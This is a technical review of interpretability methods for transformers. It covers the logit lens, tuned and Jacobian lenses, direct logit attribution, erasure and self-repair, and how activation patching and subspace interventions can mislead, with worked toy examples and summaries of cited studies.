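When a transformer runs, it applies the unembedding matrix only to the final layer's vector. Researchers often apply it to vectors from earlier layers too, to see what the network has computed partway through. This is always possible because every layer reads from and adds to a residual stream of the same width. But the meaning of the result depends on what later layers do with the earlier vector, and the readout weights don't show that.

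### Two formulas and three premises

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds. In a network with $L$ layers, the final vector is

$$z = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1} + \cdots + F_L.$$

The logit lens leaves out the later additions and treats $h_\ell$ as if it were the final vector:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{W_U G h_\ell}{\sigma(h_\ell)}\right).$$

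Direct logit attribution applies the readout to the output $c$ of a single component, but divides by the scale of the true final vector. The result, $W_U G c / \sigma(z)$, is the component's direct effect on the logits, as the first section showed, and it needs no further premise. But researchers usually want to conclude something stronger, such as that a model has settled on "Paris" by layer 20, or that a particular head is how the model arrives at "Paris". Those conclusions need three premises:

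1. Later layers leave the vector in place.
2. Earlier layers represent a concept along the same direction as the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this as the logit lens's basic assumption.
3. The vector influences the output directly and not by way of later components.

A stream with two coordinates shows how the logit lens can mislead. Suppose the row of $W_U$ for "Mars" is $(0, 1)$ and the row for "general" is $(1, 0)$. After layer $\ell$ the stream is $(3, 0)$, and the later layers move the first coordinate into the second by adding $(-3, 3)$. Ignoring normalisation, the final vector is $(0, 3)$ and the model outputs "Mars". At layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives "general" a logit of 3 and "Mars" a logit of 0. The stream already contains the vector that the later layers turn into "Mars", but the lens decodes it as "general".

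### Heads that erase another head's output

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up room in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To track how much of a vector $b$ remains in the stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

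$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

If a head writes $b = (2, 0)$ and the stream is then $(2, 3)$, the ratio is 1. If a later head adds $(-1.8, 1)$, the stream becomes $(0.2, 4)$ and the ratio falls to 0.1.

Researchers tracked how much of the output of head 2 in layer 0, the first layer, remained in later layers across 300 samples of text. The ratio of remaining to original output stayed near 1 through the next layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output.

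Opposite directions alone could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues also intervened on the value inputs, which an attention head copies information from. They subtracted the first head's output from the value inputs of the six later heads and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so the six heads mostly stop erasing the first head's output when it is missing from their value inputs.

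This erasing affects direct logit attribution. For the difference between the model's top two predictions, the first head's attribution had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing. On average, the erasing cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which the attribution misleads. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom" rather than "top". The first head has a high attribution for this preference, but it hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. The same replacement made a large difference for four other heads with high attributions on each prompt. The first head evidently raises "bottom" relative to "top" whatever the text is about, so it isn't how the model works out what comes after "either on the top or on the".

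Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head makes no direct contribution to these predictions. But if the direct effect is defined by holding later components fixed, the head does make a direct contribution, and the attribution measures it correctly. It is a mistake to treat this number as the head's total effect, because later heads cancel most of it, as in the earlier example where $Y = 2A + M$ and $M = -2A$. Testing a single prompt also isn't enough to tell whether the head responds to the prompt or always pushes towards the same word, so Janiak and colleagues recommend trying prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching.

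The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. But it does show that we can't assume a vector stays in the stream just because nothing in the architecture forces a later layer to remove it.

### How directions drift between layers

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, the model for which it was introduced in 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documented that it did much worse on several later models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half of the layers was often the input word rather than a plausible next word.

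They also found that the lens is biased, meaning that it systematically gives some words more probability than the model's final output does. They averaged the probabilities from the lens and from the final output over a large amount of text, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they match. It was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. A word whose probability rises through the layers in a lens reading may therefore do so on nearly every input, regardless of how the model processes the particular input being studied.

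Belrose and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. First, the later layers' additions to the stream don't average to zero, so leaving them out shifts the vector away from what $W_U$ normally receives. Second, the further apart two layers are, the less similarly their hidden vectors vary, and the last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$:

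$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training fits $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This made the predictions much better and much less biased. Directions that strongly affected the tuned lens also tended to affect the model's own output.

However, a lens trained to predict the network's output can use early clues to guess the answer before the network has computed it. This is useful for forecasting the output, but someone studying the intermediate steps needs to know what the vector contains at that layer.

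### The Jacobian lens

A newer method corrects for drift without training on the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. It asks how a small change to an earlier vector changes the final one. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which they average:

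$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{lens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The average runs over a thousand text samples, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

In the two-coordinate example, the later layers move the first coordinate into the second, so

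$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the lens correctly gives "Mars". The correction is exact here because the later layers are linear. In a real network the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, and an average can only be roughly right. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a refinement that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each and combines the results.

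The three lenses give different results on one prompt in the study, where the model has to identify the planet Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" from lower to higher layers. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments and unrelated words below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens ranks "red" above "Mars" from 38% onwards. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

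Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also measured how closely the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree at each depth. In the first third of the network, the two lenses almost never gave the same top word, and neither gave meaningful words. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, their directions for the same word became much more similar, with the average cosine rising to around 0.7, but they still rarely agreed on the top word. Their readings converged from about 62% of the depth and were practically identical in the last few layers.

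Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, counted disagreements on a practical task. They gave Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, 125 prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The model went along with the falsehood in 29 cases. For these, they checked whether the true answer was among a lens's ten highest-ranked words:

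| Depth in the network | Found by the Jacobian lens | Found by the logit lens | Prompts on which the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 |

In the first band, six of the ten disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens and four favoured the logit lens, which looks like noise. Between 61% and 94%, all four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but four cases are too few to be statistically significant, and the differences were modest. The Jacobian lens ranked the true answer eighth or ninth, while the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st, just outside the cut-off. Over all 125 prompts, the two lenses gave the true answer a different rank in only 14. So the choice of lens matters a great deal in early layers, where both are unreliable, and less in the layers where people mostly use them.

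The Jacobian lens may do better mainly because it covers words the model might produce later as well as the next word, which is all the logit lens targets, rather than because it aligns layers better. A model reading "Michael Jordan" may already have retrieved "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in the workspace paper's tests. These versions still seemed better in earlier layers when people inspected them by eye.

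### Readings that interventions have confirmed

Some lens readings have passed a direct test, in which researchers change the part of the vector that corresponds to the reading and then run the rest of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the stream lay along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts at every position and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

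On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step like this, swapping the intermediate produced the answer that fitted the new one in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "ant" could have contained a bit of "6", which would make the test less informative. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model uses the intermediate to compute the answer. The reviewer's team replicated the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, although the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

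The results were weaker in a test that used the same concepts in several different questions. For example, after the researchers exchanged France for China, the model should name China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens had already shown the number words only weakly, so either the model handles small numbers some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

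Similar tests have supported the logit lens, at least in later layers. In the greater-than study described earlier, path patching reproduced the patterns from direct logit attribution. Davide and Collovà took 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B repeated a falsehood while the lens showed the true answer, and removed the direction for the false word from the stream. Two human annotators judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction of the same size corrected none. By a cruder automatic check, directions from the logit lens worked about as well as those from the Jacobian lens, restoring 12 answers compared with 13.

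In Claude models, by contrast, removing Jacobian lens directions changed the output on multi-step questions about twice as much as removing logit lens directions did. Depth may explain the difference, because Davide and Collovà intervened only between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, where the two lenses are nearly the same.

Even a confirmed reading shows only part of an algorithm. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and 21, 42 and 49 became the Jacobian lens's top-ranked token in that order at increasing depth. Activation patching confirmed that each value mattered at the depth where it appeared. This establishes the order of the steps, which inspecting $W_U$ alone could not do. But it doesn't show how the network adds 4 and 17, and the previous sections described several ways a network might. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes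 the same distinction between finding the variables a network stores and finding the algorithm that computes them.

### Vectors that act through later layers

A vector can have a large effect on the answer even if its projection onto $W_U$ is meaningless, because later layers may use it. Function vectors are an example. To make one for a task such as giving antonyms, researchers average the residual stream over prompts with several worked examples and subtract its average over prompts with none. Adding the difference to the stream on a new prompt can make the model do the task without examples.

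Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected that steering with function vectors would fail wherever the logit lens could not find the right answer. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering counted as successful if it gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and the lens did if its top ten words at its best layer included the right one for more than 10% of the examples.

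In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could not find the answer, while in only three the lens found the answer but steering failed. Even function vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy projected onto incoherent lists of words. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens could typically find answers only at layers 28 to 32. A vector inserted that early passes through most of the network before the output. It seems to specify which task to do, and later layers produce the answer.

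The figure of ten out of 72 is less certain than this general picture because the two measurements are not quite comparable. The lens readings came from ordinary runs without steering and were checked for the answer at a single position, whereas steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens. If a steered model wrote a quotation mark and then the right word, that would count as a success for steering but not for the lens.

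Nadaf checked whether a better decoder would close the gap. A version of the tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps, but it could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not undo a rotation as Belrose and colleagues' full matrix can. A small neural network trained to decode the answers succeeded in five of the ten cases, so in those five the information was present in a form the lens misses. In the other five, no decoder recovered it.

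A lens can also correctly read a concept that the model isn't using for the task at hand. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" whatever they asked about the passages. After they swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model reported the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using other information about the language.

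Direct logit attribution faces the same difficulty when a component serves later layers as well as the output. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, deal with it by separating the two roles. They translate small transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. In the translated program, the logits are a sum over paths through the network,

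$$\text{logits} = \sum_i W_U C_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the information that path $i$ carries, such as counts of the tokens seen so far, and $C_i$ combines the weights along the path. Each term applies the readout to one path's contribution.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the main task is deciding which to keep. Huang and colleagues try replacing each path's term in the logits with a constant, and drop the term if the model's behaviour barely changes. They prune the connections from $v_i$ to later layers separately, so a path can lose its term in the logits but remain in the program because a later layer depends on it. Its projection onto the vocabulary was then a side effect of information that the network uses for something else, and a researcher who looked only at the projection would misjudge the path's purpose.

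The method accepts a program if it makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. It often produced short, readable programs for models that could handle inputs longer than those in training, but it failed on models that couldn't. It requires replacing the normalisation with a linear step, as in the models without normalisation discussed earlier.

### Do Llama models "think in English"?

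All three premises matter in a dispute about how multilingual models work. Llama-2's training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet the model can translate between French and Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to see whether the model uses English as an intermediate step. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". The model correctly answered with the Chinese word for "flower", but the logit lens ranked the English word "flower" highest in the intermediate layers.

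In the largest Llama-2 model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave almost uniform probabilities up to about layer 40. From there to layer 70 it favoured the English version of the right answer, and in the last ten layers it favoured the Chinese version. The researchers saw much the same pattern in smaller Llama-2 models, in other languages, and when the task was to fill in a missing word. The main exception was copying a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese version rose alongside that of the English one.

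The lens's top word can change from English to Chinese even if the model doesn't translate into English first, because the lens can only score a vector against the words in the vocabulary, and some word always has to come first. Suppose that one coordinate of the stream stands for the concept of a flower and another for the language. Let the English word's row in $W_U$ be $(1, -0.5)$ and the Chinese word's row be $(0.8, 0.5)$. A vector of $(10, 0)$ contains the concept but no language. Its logits are 10 and 8, so between the two words the lens gives English 88%. If later layers add 6 to the language coordinate, the logits become 7 and 11, and Chinese gets 98%, although the model never represented anything as English.

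Wendler and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind. They measured how closely the stream aligns with the rows of $W_U$, compared with how closely those rows align with each other. The alignment was about 20% until around layer 70, where it rose to 30%. Most of the vector in the "English" layers therefore lay in directions with little influence on the lens. They suggest that the middle layers work with concepts rather than words of any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because so much of the training data was English.

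Patching provides evidence that doesn't depend on $W_U$. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2 7B on two translation prompts, for example one taking "book" from German to Italian and the other "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the stream at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

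- Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layers 12 to 16, it answered "limone", which is Italian for "lemon".
- From about layer 17, it answered "libro", which is Italian for "book".

So the output language is settled at that position before the concept arrives, and researchers can change one without the other.

The remaining explanations were that the model represents concepts independently of language, or that it has a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To choose between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages, none of them English. They patched the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt, at the word to be translated. The model translated the concept into Chinese even more reliably than with a vector from a single prompt. This favors the first explanation,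 because averaging vectors tied to different languages should have obscured the concept. Averaging over different contexts in the same two languages brought no such improvement. One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may account for part of the gain. Five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, also did better with the average.

The patching experiments are strong evidence that languages share a representation in the middle layers, but they do not by themselves rule out that this representation is English. If Llama-2 translated every word into English first, all five prompts would produce the same English representation, and averaging them would be just as harmless. The case against calling it English rests on its weak alignment with $W_U$ and on the fact that the lens can show a concept only as a word.

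In a Claude model, directions associated with English words can affect an answer in Chinese. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". They say that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

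*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* is more cautious, though it concludes that the evidence on balance favours English as the default. English and Chinese words with the same meaning probably have similar directions, so swapping two English words would also swap much of what they share with their Chinese equivalents. English words may also have slightly larger rows in $W_U$, which would put them at the top of the list more often. In the toy example above, which has both features, swapping "big" and "long" would change the Chinese answer whether the directions stood for English words or for concepts that English words happen to match best.

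## What interventions on earlier layers add, and where they mislead

Researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside a Claude model, and its answer changed from 8 to 6. This tested whether the model gets the number of legs from the animal, which cannot be settled by reading the unembedding matrix. Interventions on earlier layers can test whether a network uses a component, whether information takes a particular route, and whether the answer depends on a particular intermediate quantity, but these claims need different experiments.

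### Matching the experiment to the claim

To test whether a network uses a component, researchers ablate it. If the network does use it, the output should get worse on the inputs where the component matters. Removing one unit distinguished the two parity networks in this way. If the output stays the same on those inputs, the network does not need the component, but the intact network might still use it, because another component could take over after the ablation.

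Ablation does not show where a component sends its output. A head and a later neuron can both matter even if the neuron never reads what the head writes. Path patching tests the connection itself. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network:

1. List the routes that matter according to the claim.
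2. Run the network on one input, but give all the other routes the values they would have on a different input.
3. Compare the result with the ordinary output. A large change refutes the claim, because some route outside the list must matter too.

They applied this to the standard account of induction heads, using a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with induction heads predicts "athan". On this account, a head in the first layer labels each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the token labeled "N" and copies it.

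The routes in this account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads do. On this scale, 100% means the listed routes reproduce the model's loss on every text, and 0% means they do no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at the texts where the account still failed and saw that one of the induction heads also seemed to promote words that had appeared earlier, whether or not the context matched. Adding routes for this behavior raised the figure to 73.5%. Applying $W_U$ to the head's output would show the copied word in either case, but not how the head selected it.

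Testing a claim about an intermediate quantity requires an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction of the exact output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. The claim is that some location inside the network holds $x+y$. A researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the activation at that location, and puts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the claim is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the network ignores the location, and 15 would mean that the location holds the whole sum. Any output except 12 refutes the claim. Confirming it completely would require testing every pair of inputs, a million pairs even for single digits.

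### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used both the readout and ablation to measure the importance of each attention and MLP layer in their 32-layer Chinchilla model. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. From the unembedding, they computed direct logit attribution, which gives a layer's direct effect. For ablation, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputed the later layers, which gives its total effect. Both measures used the logit of the model's top token, relative to the average logit.

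The unembedding measure of a layer's effect was larger than the ablation measure for most prompts and layers, and the two were poorly correlated except in late layers. The researchers had expected ablation to show the larger effect, because it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

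At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly adds 1.0 to a logit lowers the logit by only about 0.3. At attention layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how later layers responded, and almost all of that response came from the MLPs. By contrast, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so a readout analysis would miss most of their importance.

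McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how a total effect can disappear. A component outputs $x$, a later one outputs $f$, and the result is $y = x + f$. Suppose that $x$ is normally 5:

| Later component | $y$ in the intact network | $y$ after removing $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels $x$: $f = -x$ | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Replaces $x$: $f = 0$ normally, 5 when $x$ is missing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

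Removing $x$ has a direct effect of −5 and a total effect of zero in both rows. But $x$ never helps to produce the result in the first row, while it produces the whole result in the second. So when an ablation has no total effect, we can't tell whether later layers erase the component's output or a backup fully replaces it.

One remedy is to remove the main component first and then look for its backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on a task in which GPT-2 Small reads a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to" and correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found three main attention heads that copy the name, along with eight backup heads. Ranking the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more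 important they became after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample, and a whole layer is a lot to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on text from the models' training distribution. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

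where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports that when an attention head is ablated, later components can compensate for the loss. This self-repair appeared in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

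Part of the repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are its scale before and after the ablation, and no other component responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

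Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale falls by about 2%, so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, but they treat this only as a rough guide.

The same formula suggests that measuring a single logit exaggerates this kind of repair. If the closest rival token has a logit of 13, rescaling raises that logit by 0.26, so the correct token's lead falls by 0.47, almost the full 0.5.

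A few neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for another part. They had been opposing the head's contribution, and opposed it less once the head was removed. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Which neurons did this depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

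Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were actively repairing themselves, but now suspect that much self-repair is a side effect of forcing a model into unusual states. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that appear to repair the network after an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact network, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

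To test this, they changed the signal from a component gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

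$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 replaces it with its value on the partner statement.

Standard ablations do not control the dose on this scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes the activation past its value for the false one, and a dose of 2 for the false statement, which doubles the existing signal. Setting the neuron to zero therefore does not remove its information. Replacing activations with their average gives a dose near zero overall, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations are close together.

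Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict at different doses. They fitted a straight line to each:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those 68. These 52 are counterweights, which oppose the verdict more strongly as the core's signal increases. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance in each of the four models.

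This result matters because a single deletion cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup. In the toy model, if the later component is $f = -0.7x$, it rises linearly from −3.5 to −1.75 to 0 as $x$ falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0. The measurements resemble this linear change, whereas a backup that starts only when $x$ disappears would stay at zero and then jump.

This is good evidence that a fixed counterweight can look like repair, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The 81 directions came from a search for output weights that promote or suppress words about truth, and the main experiments cover one task at one position in the text. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, while the other three remain unexplained.

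Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures are compatible because giving a neuron its partner's activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, while removing a head usually does.

### The replacement value is part of the question

Two ways of removing the same component can test different claims. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, while giving the head an input containing a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that N is a number, information that noise destroys but a different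 number preserves. Noise can therefore be used to test whether the head matters at all, but a different number is better suited to studying how the model compares numbers.

Replacements can also create activations that no input produces, even if every part of them came from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured such shifts in three common intervention methods on real networks.

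A shift in an activation is harmless if movement in that direction doesn't affect later layers. It misleads if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the network may then produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

### The subspace-patching illusion

The most disputed example involves patching along a single direction instead of replacing a whole component. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, in which researchers train the direction so that patching along it gives the answer they predict.

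Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed with a direction the network does not use. Their smallest example copies a number $x$ from input to output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the number. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though the output would change if it weren't. If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch turns variation in the first unit into a nonzero value in the second, which changes the output as if the direction stored the input.

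An MLP layer has plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in the space of neurons have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues trained two directions for the name task, one in the neurons of an MLP and one in the residual stream. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit lead of the right name, with values over 100% meaning that the wrong name led on average:

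| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot reach the output eliminates most of the direction's effect. Patching the entire layer slightly helps the right name. The stream direction works in all three tests. Makelov and colleagues also found MLP directions that appeared to work even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They accept that a layer could contain two real signals that cancel each other, but consider this unlikely.

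In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also make three specific objections.

They first apply the test in the table's second row to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the number. After they remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the right answer. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If one rescales it to length 1, as they say Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives 5, as it also does for the illusory direction. The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in a network where only one direction affects the output, so we can learn little from the example about a layer with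 768 such directions.

Their second objection is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. A percentage drop in the logit lead can also mislead, because lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the lead without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same answer, so one that removes half the lead still matters.

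The third objection concerns a separate experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may only return the other answer. This objection does not apply to the name task, whose test used new names and sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also found a strong direction in the residual stream (70% of answers matched the prediction) and a very weak one in the MLP (4%). The two groups mostly agree about what happens in GPT-2 but disagree about whether a direction that works only through a normally inactive route counts as a discovery or an error. It is an error to claim that the intact model uses that direction.

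In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to study how often this error might occur. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on during an intervention. They then trained directions on a pronoun task in the altered models. For the kinds of pathway that push neurons outside their normal range, the planted pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successes. Common measures of how far an activation had moved from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting these cases.

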